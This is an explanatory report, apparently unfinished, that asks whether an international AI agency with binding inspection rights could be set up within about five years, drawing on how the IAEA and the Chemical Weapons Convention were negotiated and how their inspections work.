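# Could an International AI Agency with Binding Inspection Rights Be Negotiated and Working Within Several Years?

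## What a binding inspection right is and how a treaty agency comes into being

An international AI agency with binding inspection rights would be a treaty body whose inspectors could enter the places where companies and governments build the most capable AI systems, and no member state could lawfully turn them away. No such agency exists. Whether states could agree on one and have it working within about five years became a practical question in 2026, when people with quite different interests began to ask for outside checks on AI. In July, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met to discuss AI and nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), from the same month, calls for a coordinated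 slowdown of frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose models), backed by verification (all the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of the three companies want outsiders to test frontier models before release and favour a body with international reach, though on terms that the United States would set. Fortune (2026) noted that some experts have in mind a deal like those on nuclear arms. Heads of government followed with a statement in September.

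### What makes the right binding

A binding inspection right gives an outside body the legal power to enter sites and see records, and a state that has accepted the treaty may not refuse. The state consents once, when it joins, and that consent covers inspections not yet planned. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, for instance, each member "shall permit" an inspection that another member has properly requested. A government can still block inspectors, but it would then be in breach of the treaty, and the other members would have to decide how to respond.

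Most current checking of AI lacks this feature. In voluntary testing, a company gives a model to a government laboratory or a private evaluator, and can decline to do so next time. In self-reporting, the developer describes its own model and no one inspects it. In peer review, government experts read and question one another's reports, but they see only what the state under review chooses to show them. Any of these can yield good information, but they all leave the decision about access to the party that has something to lose from it.

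A national regulator with a power of entry can bind companies at home, but it gives foreign governments no assurance, because they have only the regulator's word to rely on.

National law also matters because a treaty binds states, while most chemical plants and data centres belong to companies. A member state therefore has to give international inspectors legal access to private sites. Australia's chemical weapons statute (Australian Government, 2014) covers international challenge inspections, warrants and agreements for particular facilities, and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. An AI treaty would need similar laws in every country with a large data centre.

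States sometimes inspect each other instead of leaving inspection to an agency. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, which is less than half but about ten times the rate for two-state treaties. Larger treaties use institutions more often partly because a hundred governments cannot easily arrange to inspect one another, and because a neutral team's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

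### Routine, challenge and special inspections

A routine inspection is a regular visit to a site that the state has declared. A declaration is the state's formal report of the sites, materials or activities that the treaty covers. At an Indian chemical plant, for example, inspectors hear a briefing of at most three hours and then have the right to tour the site, ask questions and inspect records, guided by NACWC, India's authority for the chemical weapons treaty. Access is much narrower under the standard nuclear agreement, which limits inspectors on routine visits to the accounting records and certain "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance. Routine visits are a good test of whether a declaration is correct but not of whether it is complete, because a state with a secret plant will not have listed it.

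Challenge inspections exist to close that gap. These are short-notice visits to any site, declared or not, at the request of another treaty party. If a government suspects that a neighbour's pesticide factory makes nerve agent, it can ask for inspectors, and the neighbour may learn of the request only 12 hours before they reach the border. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, called this right a key part of verifying compliance with the chemical treaty.

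Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless a council of member states stops it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires three quarters of all council members to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. On paper this is about as strong as an inspection right gets, but a state has to request the inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to do so when a great power backs the suspect.

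The nuclear counterpart, the special inspection, is weaker. The nuclear agency may request one in addition to its routine visits when it finds a state's information inadequate. For example, if samples from a plant imply more plutonium than the state has reported, the agency may ask to see an unlisted waste store. The two sides must consult at once, and the extra access depends at first on the state's agreement. If the state does not agree, the matter goes to dispute settlement, or, if the agency's governing board judges access essential and urgent, the board can call on the state to act without delay. A special inspection is therefore binding only at the end of a procedure, so a determined state can gain some time.

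All of these visits can expose secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty, and few governments would accept them without some protection. The usual protection is managed access, which lets a host shield secrets during an inspection while still showing that it complies. At a data centre, the operator might switch off the screens and cover the cabling but let inspectors count the chips and read the power meters. Under the chemical treaty, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate compliance, and if it does not want to give full access, it must try to agree with the team on another way to establish the facts. The inspectors then assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, so hiding too much counts against the host.

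### From mandate to first inspection

A treaty body begins with a mandate, which is a decision by the UN General Assembly or another group of states to negotiate on a stated subject. In the summer of 2026, the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by the first report from its scientific panel (Brookings, 2026). The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and the panel gives advice, but neither negotiates treaties.

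Negotiation ends when the states adopt a text, by consensus or by vote. If the rule is consensus, a single government can hold up adoption. States then sign the treaty. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to admit inspectors before it ratifies. Ratification is the state's final consent to be bound, and it usually follows approval by the state's parliament. According to the United Nations' treaty handbook, the interval between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws they need, and there is generally no time limit. Some states sign but never ratify.

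A state may also try to join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for itself. A reservation against inspections would defeat the purpose of an inspection treaty, so the drafters of the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties prohibited reservations to the articles.

Entry into force is the date on which the treaty becomes law for its parties. Negotiators normally set it between thirty days and twelve months after the last required ratification. Before then, a temporary body called a preparatory commission has to do much of the practical work, including hiring staff, writing procedures and buying equipment. The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) created their commission on the day the statute opened for signature in October 1956, before anyone had ratified it. The commission had 18 member states and could draw on a United Nations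 loan. It had to plan the first budget, the permanent staff and the choice of a headquarters.

Even with a commission at work, routine inspections cannot begin as soon as the treaty enters into force, because inspectors need declarations to check. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have 30 days to submit theirs. The first inspection comes next, and full coverage may come much later. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, so full coverage for AI would mean that every country with a large stock of AI compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) had joined.

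### Rules for entry into force

Negotiators choose which ratifications will bring a treaty into force, and that choice can determine whether it ever takes effect. Most treaties need ratification by a certain number of states, whichever they are. Others also require that those states include named powers or account for a given share of whatever the treaty regulates. A few need ratification by every state on a list.

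| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court statute | Any 60 states | July 1998 | July 2002 |
| IAEA statute | 18 states, including three of five named powers | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 states or regional bodies with two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances | September 1987 | January 1989 |
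| Kyoto Protocol on climate | 55 states, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |

Requiring only a set number of ratifications, from any states, is the safest way to bring a treaty into force, but the treaty may then start without the states that matter. The International Criminal Court opened without the United States, Russia or China. Their absence seriously limits the court, but an AI agency would be limited even more without the United States and China, because it would have little to inspect if it could not enter their data centres.

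Drafters name particular states, or a category of them, to avoid this. According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, such a condition ensures that the states with the largest stake become parties from the outset, but it normally delays entry into force. The length of the delay depends on whether the named powers want the treaty. By 19 July 1957 the Soviet Union was the only one of the five to have ratified the IAEA statute. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States all deposited their ratifications on 29 July, according to United Nations treaty records, and the statute took effect that day, as the UK Parliament's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* entry confirms. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols had similar conditions, but Montreal took under a year and a half to enter into force and Kyoto took more than seven years, because the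 United States ratified only Montreal.

An AI treaty could take effect once states with a set share of world compute had ratified it, as Kyoto did with emissions. The threshold would need to be chosen carefully, because at 55%, any state that held 46% or more could block the treaty by not ratifying it.

If a treaty can take effect only after every state on a list ratifies it, any of those states can block it. Each of the 44 states listed in the test-ban treaty has this veto, however small its nuclear programme, and the treaty is still not in force after thirty years. The states that have ratified it may meet to look for ways to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement.

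### Provisional application and American consent

Governments that do not want to wait for a treaty to enter into force can apply it provisionally, carrying out all or part of it before then. This is lawful if the treaty allows it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Commodity agreements rely on a similar device, provisional entry into force among the states that are ready. By the United Nations' count, five of six successive cocoa agreements from 1972 onward never entered into force definitively.

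Provisional application is a weak basis for inspections because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end it at any time by giving notice. A government that objected to an inspection could therefore withdraw instead of refusing the inspectors entry. Provisional application could still save a year or two among states that intend to ratify anyway.

The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, can join an international agreement in several ways. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. This takes a simple majority in each house, although the Senate often needs 60 votes to end debate. The president can also make an executive agreement on presidential authority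 alone, which is the fastest route and the easiest for a successor to undo.

A US president acting alone could start the process of joining an inspection agreement but is unlikely to be able to finish it. A federal arms control statute bars the executive from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with the authority of Congress, though whether AI compute would count as armaments is an open question. Even if the statute does not apply, an agreement that sent foreign inspectors into private data centres would probably need legislation to provide for warrants, penalties and funding.

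### Five years and four dates

"Several years" here means about five, from late 2026 to the end of 2031. An agency is operational once its inspectors have made a first visit that the host could not lawfully refuse. Having a headquarters and a director-general is not enough, and rehearsals and visits by invitation do not count. A visit made while the treaty is being applied provisionally counts if the duty to admit inspectors was in effect when they arrived.

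The precedents can be compared by four dates: the start of talks, agreement on the text, entry into force and the first inspection. A treaty can move quickly between two of these dates and very slowly between the next two, so a single figure for the total time would hide the difference.

An agency can also receive its inspection rights years after it is founded. The IAEA's 1956 statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", but only for projects that the agency assists and activities that states have asked it to cover. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary dates its first field inspection to 1962, about five years after the agency opened, and the first comprehensive safeguards agreements to a decade after that. When governments concluded the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, they could hand the inspections to an agency that was already more than ten years old. *A Tentative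 Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's proposal to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that AI has no such body, so the proposed treaty has to create one.

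## The International Atomic Energy Agency: a quick founding and slow inspection rights

The IAEA was the second attempt to put nuclear energy under international control. The first, in 1946, would have created a much stronger body, but it failed.

### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating nuclear weapons, which only the United States then had, and of limiting nuclear energy to peaceful uses. In March an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if governments kept running their own nuclear plants. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that could make bomb material, and to license and inspect the rest. David Fischer describes what became of the idea in *History of the International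 Atomic Energy Agency*. He helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked at the agency until 1981, so this is an insider's account, though a fairly frank one.

Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the commission in June 1946 and added penalties for states that broke the rules. No power would be able to veto the authority's decisions, which Soviet leaders found especially hard to accept. Each permanent member of the Security Council can block a decision, and the Soviet Union relied on that protection because the West had most of the votes in the United Nations.

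On 19 June, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that states should first conclude a convention banning nuclear weapons, then destroy the existing ones within three months of its entry into force, and only then discuss controls. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the Americans still had their bombs, and under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. In June 1947 the Soviet government offered a system of reports and inspections that would have applied to both powers, but the United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. After 200 sessions, the commission gave up at the end of 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

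Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Fischer thinks Stalin had no intention of stopping while the United States kept its weapons. A government that believes it is behind in AI but can catch up would have a similar reason to delay inspections.

### Less than four years to an agency

President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Governments would hand over some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower hoped these contributions would gradually reduce the stocks available for bombs. He said states could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to agree on worldwide inspection. States founded the agency quickly partly because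 Eisenhower had set aside worldwide inspection, the hardest question.

The Soviet government was dismissive at first. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, objected that spreading reactors around the world would also spread the material for weapons. An American official who was present later admitted that Molotov understood the technical problem better than the US Secretary of State did. On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead even without Soviet participation.

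A small group of countries drafted the agency's statute. In early 1955 the United States, Britain and France began work in Washington with the uranium-producing countries Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal. They planned to agree on the statute among themselves and found the agency before inviting others to join. In July 1955 the Soviet Union changed its mind and asked to take part. It joined the group in February 1956 along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the twelve countries finished the draft in eight weeks.

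Eighty-two states attended the conference that opened in New York on 20 September 1956 to approve the statute. The twelve had also drafted the rules of procedure, which required the support of two thirds of the participants for any amendment and gave delegations only eight working days to propose one. The conference approved the text on 23 October with few substantive changes.

The ratification rule also helped. Only three of the five named powers had to ratify, so no single one could block the statute, and the Western powers could have brought it into force without the Soviet Union. The statute took effect on 29 July 1957, 3.6 years after Eisenhower's speech, and 26 states had ratified it by then.

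### Nuclear help in return for safeguards

Under the statute, a member state that received a reactor, fuel or other nuclear supplies through the agency had to promise not to use them for any military purpose. It also had to accept safeguards, the agency's term for the records, reports and inspections it uses to check such promises. A member that requested no supplies only had to pay its share of the budget. It did not have to admit inspectors, and it could export reactors without involving the agency.

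Some governments thought even this went too far. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led the Indian delegation, complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the agency's board of governors, would be able to dominate the countries they helped. India obtained wording that limited safeguards to those relevant to each project. The IAEA's statute also requires the agency to work with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States", subject to the statute and to states' agreements with the agency.

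Thailand, evidently with American encouragement, proposed that the agency should also be able to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. The conference accepted the clause, although some delegates thought it naive because they could not imagine a government asking for inspectors. It later became a legal basis for inspecting the entire nuclear programmes of more than a hundred countries. The drafters of an AI statute could easily include a similar clause, which might make a later amendment unnecessary.

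The bargain worked badly because states could get the same goods elsewhere. By the end of 1959 the United States had made nuclear co-operation agreements with 42 countries. Many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly governments directly and apply American safeguards. The Soviet Union, which had agreements with 26 countries by 1968, asked its customers only to promise peaceful use and return the spent fuel.

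The largest nuclear programmes outside the existing nuclear powers were likely to be in Western Europe. In 1958 the United States agreed to let EURATOM, the new atomic energy community of six states there, run the checks on American supplies to its own members. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower, and the US representative on its board warned that Washington might as well consider the agency finished. But the administration cared more about European unity, and the agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for nearly twenty years. An AI agency that offered computing power or advanced models in return for inspections would face the same problem if companies sold them without conditions.

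### One small reactor at a time

The agency's board was divided even over whether to have a safeguards division. In June 1958 it voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to do without one for the time being. Canada in effect donated natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked for IAEA safeguards, largely to give the agency something to inspect and get the system started. The board debated the arrangement, which covered one small reactor, for several days before approving it in January 1959 by 16 votes to 2.

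Members could not repeat that debate for every shipment, so the agency drew up general rules. The board approved its first safeguards document (INFCIRC/26) on 31 January 1961. It covered only reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal power, which in practice meant research and experimental ones. A companion document in June set out how inspectors should behave. A state could reject any individual inspector and choose the inspector's route into and out of the country. Before an ordinary inspection, it had to receive at least a week's notice, with the inspector's name and a list of the items to be inspected. Many governments were shocked that foreigners would enter their most advanced laboratories, and they resented it more because the nuclear powers were exempt.

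The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, to verify the design of a research reactor in Norway that produced almost no power.

Progress became much easier in June 1963. After the Soviet Union had spent years siding with India against safeguards, its representative surprised the board by saying that his government had always regarded them as the agency's most important task. Historians have suggested several reasons for the change, including better relations after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb. Fischer is sure that the main reason was fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. Although the two superpowers agreed on very little in 1963, inspection of other countries served them both because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

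In 1965 the board approved a new safeguards document (INFCIRC/66) that covered reactors of any size. It extended the document in 1966 to plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel and in 1968 to plants that make fuel. By June 1970 it had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and four other plants. Annual spending on safeguards had risen from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.3 million. The agreements still applied only to particular plants and shipments, so a state could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another reactor next to it that the inspectors had no right to see.

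### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons closed that gap in law for most countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to place all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Latin American governments had agreed a regional treaty slightly earlier, under which Mexico brought the first comprehensive safeguards agreement into force in September 1968.

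Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that had ratified by March 1970 had 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement with the agency and a further 18 months to finish. The board therefore set up a committee open to all members, and 48 took part. Between June 1970 and March 1971 they settled a model agreement of 116 paragraphs (INFCIRC/153), which the board promptly approved. They worked quickly because the agency had spent several years on the technical questions and had tried out a draft with Finland. Finland's agreement, the first on the new model, entered into force in February 1972.

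Under such an agreement, inspectors treat a plant, or part of one, rather like a bank account. They take the opening stock of uranium or plutonium, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out and compare the result with what is there at the end:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A small difference may be just measurement error. In a 1967 trial at a plant in New York State that extracted plutonium from spent fuel, ten inspectors found a difference of less than 0.3% of the material processed. But at a plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be 24 kilograms. The agency estimates that a beginner could make a first bomb with 8 kilograms.

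The countries with the most to inspect insisted on limits. West Germany, its EURATOM partners and Japan feared that inspectors would disrupt their industries or take commercial secrets, and they would not ratify the treaty until they knew what they would have to accept. They secured the rule that confines routine inspections to agreed strategic points, as well as special arrangements under which the IAEA worked alongside EURATOM's inspectors and a Japanese national system. The agency justified these arrangements on technical grounds, which Fischer calls a convenient fiction because their purpose was to bring Germany and Japan into the treaty. The agreement with the five EURATOM states that had no nuclear weapons did not enter into force until February 1977, and Japan's did not until December of that year.

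### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

The new model gave the agency a right to verify everything that a state possessed, but in practice inspectors checked what the state had declared. In Iraq, they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme that thousands of people had worked on. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors working under a Security Council mandate discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium, along with a design for a nuclear weapon. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. They had access only to the reactors and related buildings at one end, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest.

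The inspectors' accounts were correct. All of Iraq's declared uranium was where it should have been, and the secret plants had used none of it. The routine inspections also had a weakness. The agency decided how often to visit based on the material in each reactor separately. Neither of Iraq's reactors held enough for a bomb, so inspectors went only twice a year. The two stocks together exceeded that amount, and during the war Iraq planned to seize both and build a single weapon.

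In July 1991 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the board that inspectors could find hidden plants if they had intelligence about where to look, a clear right to go there at short notice and the backing of the Security Council. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement already gave them something close to this right of access by allowing special inspections, but the agency had never used one to visit a site that a state had not declared.

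It tried to do this in North Korea. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once. Samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two places at its Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like stores for the resulting waste. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. The board gave it a month to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

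On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty; China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June after talks with the United States, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal postponed the special inspection, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

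The agency detected the false declaration, and North Korea's refusal gave other governments good reason to think it had something to hide. To that extent the inspection right worked, even though the inspectors never got in. But the consequences depended on the Security Council, where any permanent member could protect the accused, and on what the United States was willing to offer. An AI agency that relied on the Council would face a further problem, because the United States and China could each veto a resolution against itself.

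The agency's staff had meanwhile begun a wider reform, called Programme 93+2 because they hoped to finish it within two years of 1993, though it took four. They could introduce some measures under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol to provide it. A state that accepts the protocol must report much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection, and the host can ask for managed access.

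Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had the protocol in force by the end of 2024, leaving 45 without it after 27 years. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, was still urging all governments to adopt it in 2026. The protocol allows the agency to draw broader conclusions. For 75 of the 137 states, it could report that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, whereas for states without a protocol it could vouch at most for the material they had declared.

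### The agency today

The IAEA now employs roughly 2,500 people and has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. More than a third of the budget goes on nuclear verification, and the rest on work such as reactor safety and cancer treatment. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification visits and other field activities at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations, concentrating on those with the most sensitive material. Its size does not guarantee access. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reported that in September 2026 director general Rafael Grossi was still trying to restore co-operation with Iran.

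### Which clock fits an AI agency

| Step | Date | Years after Eisenhower's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Statute agreed | October 1956 | 2.9 |
| Statute in force | July 1957 | 3.6 |
| First inspection | 1962 | 8 to 9 |
| First comprehensive agreement in force (Mexico) | September 1968 | 14.7 |
| Comprehensive model agreed | March 1971 | 17.3 |
| First agreement on that model in force (Finland) | February 1972 | 18.2 |
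| Agreement with five EURATOM states in force | February 1977 | 23.2 |
| Agreement with Japan in force | December 1977 | 24.0 |
| Additional Protocol approved | May 1997 | 43.4 |

Many proposals for an AI agency take the IAEA as their model. The IAEA took 3.6 years to set up. If talks on an AI agency opened at the end of 2026 and went equally fast, the agency would exist by the middle of 2030, which would meet a target of the end of 2031. But in July 1957 the IAEA had no inspectors, no safeguards rules and nothing to inspect. An AI agency at the same stage could hold conferences and train officials, but it would not yet be operational. The IAEA arguably became operational with the inspection in Norway, though that covered only one tiny reactor in a willing country. On the same timing, the first AI inspection would come in about 2035, and comprehensive inspection rights in early 2045.

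The 18 years it took to secure inspection rights are therefore a better comparison for an agency with binding rights than the IAEA's quick founding, but they exaggerate how long the negotiating has to take. During the 1950s hardly any government was seeking comprehensive inspections, and there were few large reactors to inspect. Ireland first proposed a non-proliferation treaty in 1958, but serious drafting did not begin until 1965. Finland's agreement came six or seven years after that, and only 3.6 years after the treaty opened for signature, which is as long as the agency's founding took. Large AI data centres already exist, so an AI agency would not have to wait for an industry to develop.

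Those six or seven years depended on an agency already being in place, which AI lacks. The inspection rights gained in that time also apply to the wrong countries for this purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection, and they can withdraw material from safeguards afterwards, so the IAEA's findings about them for 2024 cover only "selected facilities". The sites that matter most for AI are in the United States and China, and in the 73 years since Eisenhower's speech the IAEA has never had a binding right to inspect everything in any of those five countries.

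## The chemical weapons treaty: strong inspection rights after long negotiation

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a binding right to inspect the nuclear powers, which the IAEA still lacks. Its rules apply equally to every member, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined. Governments created a new agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to carry out the treaty, and its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites. An AI agency would need all of this, so the treaty is its nearest precedent. The talks took more than twelve years, and the first inspection took place nearly five years after they ended.

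### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Disarmament negotiators in Geneva had chemical weapons on their agenda from 1968, but for years they made no progress because they disagreed about inspection. Western governments demanded on-site inspections, the Soviet Union and its allies regarded these as spying, and neutral countries would have settled for declarations. Ian Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, calls this disagreement the main obstacle of the 1970s. Kenyon was deputy leader of Britain's disarmament delegation from 1988 to 1992 and then ran the office that prepared for the OPCW's creation.

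The United States and the Soviet Union also held their own talks from 1976 to 1980. They never produced the joint draft they had promised, but they agreed on several things that ended up in the treaty, such as declarations, a ten-year deadline for destroying stocks, and a challenge inspection that the accused state could decline.

According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Geneva conference set up a working group on chemical weapons on 17 March 1980, but the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty text until 1984. That March, the United Nations confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent in the Iran-Iraq war, and on 18 April Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty.

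The American draft would have let inspectors visit, at short notice, any site that a government owned or controlled. That covered practically every factory in the Soviet Union, whereas most American chemical plants were private. The Soviet government dismissed the draft immediately, and a Soviet publication in the Marxists Internet Archive described it as a ploy to rule out progress. The draft still became the basis of the talks. Negotiators kept a "rolling text", with square brackets around the wording still in dispute.

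By 1984 the Soviet Union had agreed that inspectors could be present when chemical weapons stocks were destroyed. It had also accepted challenge inspections, but only ones that a state could refuse. On 6 August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Two months later, Soviet officers showed foreign delegations the chemical munitions at their Shikhany base. The change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government was also accepting on-site inspection in other arms talks.

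The United States then had second thoughts about unlimited inspection. Negotiators had realized that inspections limited to government sites would miss private plants capable of making weapons, so the right would have to cover any place at any time. But an American review found that such a right could expose unrelated military secrets, at a time when stealth aircraft had only just emerged from years of secret development. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed more protection for the inspected country. Some delegations saw the proposal as a retreat, but it became the basis of the final rules. Unlimited inspection had been easy to demand while the Soviet Union was certain to refuse it, which is a reason for caution about governments that now endorse AI inspections in principle.

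The United States and the Soviet Union had meanwhile begun to check on each other's chemical weapons. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data and visit each other's facilities. In June 1990 they agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes of agent each, from about 40,000 tonnes on the Soviet side and 29,000 on the American. Both still meant to keep some weapons until other countries had joined the global treaty, and France also wanted a reserve for retaliation. After the Gulf War of 1991, in which coalition troops had faced an Iraqi army with chemical weapons, the United States gave up its demand to keep some weapons, which cleared the way for a total ban.

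### Closing the text

In June 1992, the chairman of the talks, the German diplomat Adolf Ritter von Wagner, wrote a complete draft of the treaty, filling the many remaining gaps with his own compromises. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) records how far apart the delegations had been on challenge inspections. Some would have given the inspected country only a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and one suggestion was six months. Some wanted almost unrestricted access, while others would in exceptional cases have allowed inspectors only to fly over the site. One group wanted to require a two-thirds vote before any inspection could proceed, while another wanted inspections to proceed unless there was a consensus to stop them. The three-quarters vote needed to block an inspection was von Wagner's compromise.

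Other bargains had little to do with inspection. Russia announced in February 1992 that it could not destroy its stocks within ten years, so the chairman kept the deadline but allowed a slower start and a possible extension. China secured a clause requiring Japan to deal with the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China in 1945. Developing countries objected to Western export controls on chemicals, and Australia promised on behalf of the exporting group to review them. An AI treaty would probably face the same dispute over export controls on chips.

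How to allocate seats on the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, was among the hardest questions in the negotiations. Every country agreed that a small council would work better, but each wanted a seat. The council grew from about 30 seats in the early plans to 41. Western countries accepted the formula for allocating seats only after agreeing who would hold each of theirs for the first 16 years. The Asian countries had not settled theirs by 3 September 1992, when the conference sent the text to the United Nations. In January 1993, 130 states signed the treaty in Paris.

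### Chemical companies and trial inspections

Most of the plants were privately owned, so the treaty needed the co-operation of chemical companies. Their leaders decided early on to support a ban for the sake of their public image. The Geneva conference held informal meetings with their trade associations, and in September 1989 the Australian government brought officials and companies together in Canberra. Companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because they would lose customers if their country stayed out. The final text barred members, after three years, from trading some of the listed chemicals with non-members.

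In return, the companies got a good deal of protection. They report the quantities they make only in broad ranges, except for the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors at ordinary plants focus on the relevant production unit rather than the whole site. The negotiators also borrowed the IAEA's idea of a facility agreement, which sets out in advance how inspections at a particular plant will work.

Trial inspections helped show what was tolerable. In February 1989 the United States spent three days testing routine inspection procedures at a private American chemical plant, and the Soviet Union and others then ran similar trials. Britain held six practice challenge inspections at highly sensitive sites and used the results for a 1990 paper on managed access. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that in the British exercises, which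 continued after the treaty took effect, no building was so secret that the host could not offer some form of access, and hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious.

AI companies could run such trials now, without a treaty. But they have more to lose from inspections than chemical companies did. Chemical companies didn't make their money from nerve agent, so inspectors could look for it without learning much about their commercial products. At an AI company, inspectors would want to examine the frontier model, which is the product itself. Biotechnology companies, which also feared for their trade secrets, later opposed inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

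### Declarations and routine visits

The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless someone holds it for a permitted use, in a quantity that fits that use, so the ban also covers agents that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors need something more concrete to work with, and for them the treaty has three lists, called schedules:

| Chemicals | Examples | What a member declares |
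|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | All production; one small plant may make up to a tonne a year |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in printing inks and to make mustard gas | Making, processing or using more than a threshold, from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Production above 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Production above 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

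The OPCW checks declared weapons promptly, seals them and keeps inspectors on site while the owner destroys them. It inspects industrial sites less often when their chemicals are less dangerous. Under the original rules, it could inspect a site making Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals at most twice a year. The yearly limit for all such sites in a country was three inspections plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 of these sites could therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 could receive at most 20, enough to cover 2% of them.

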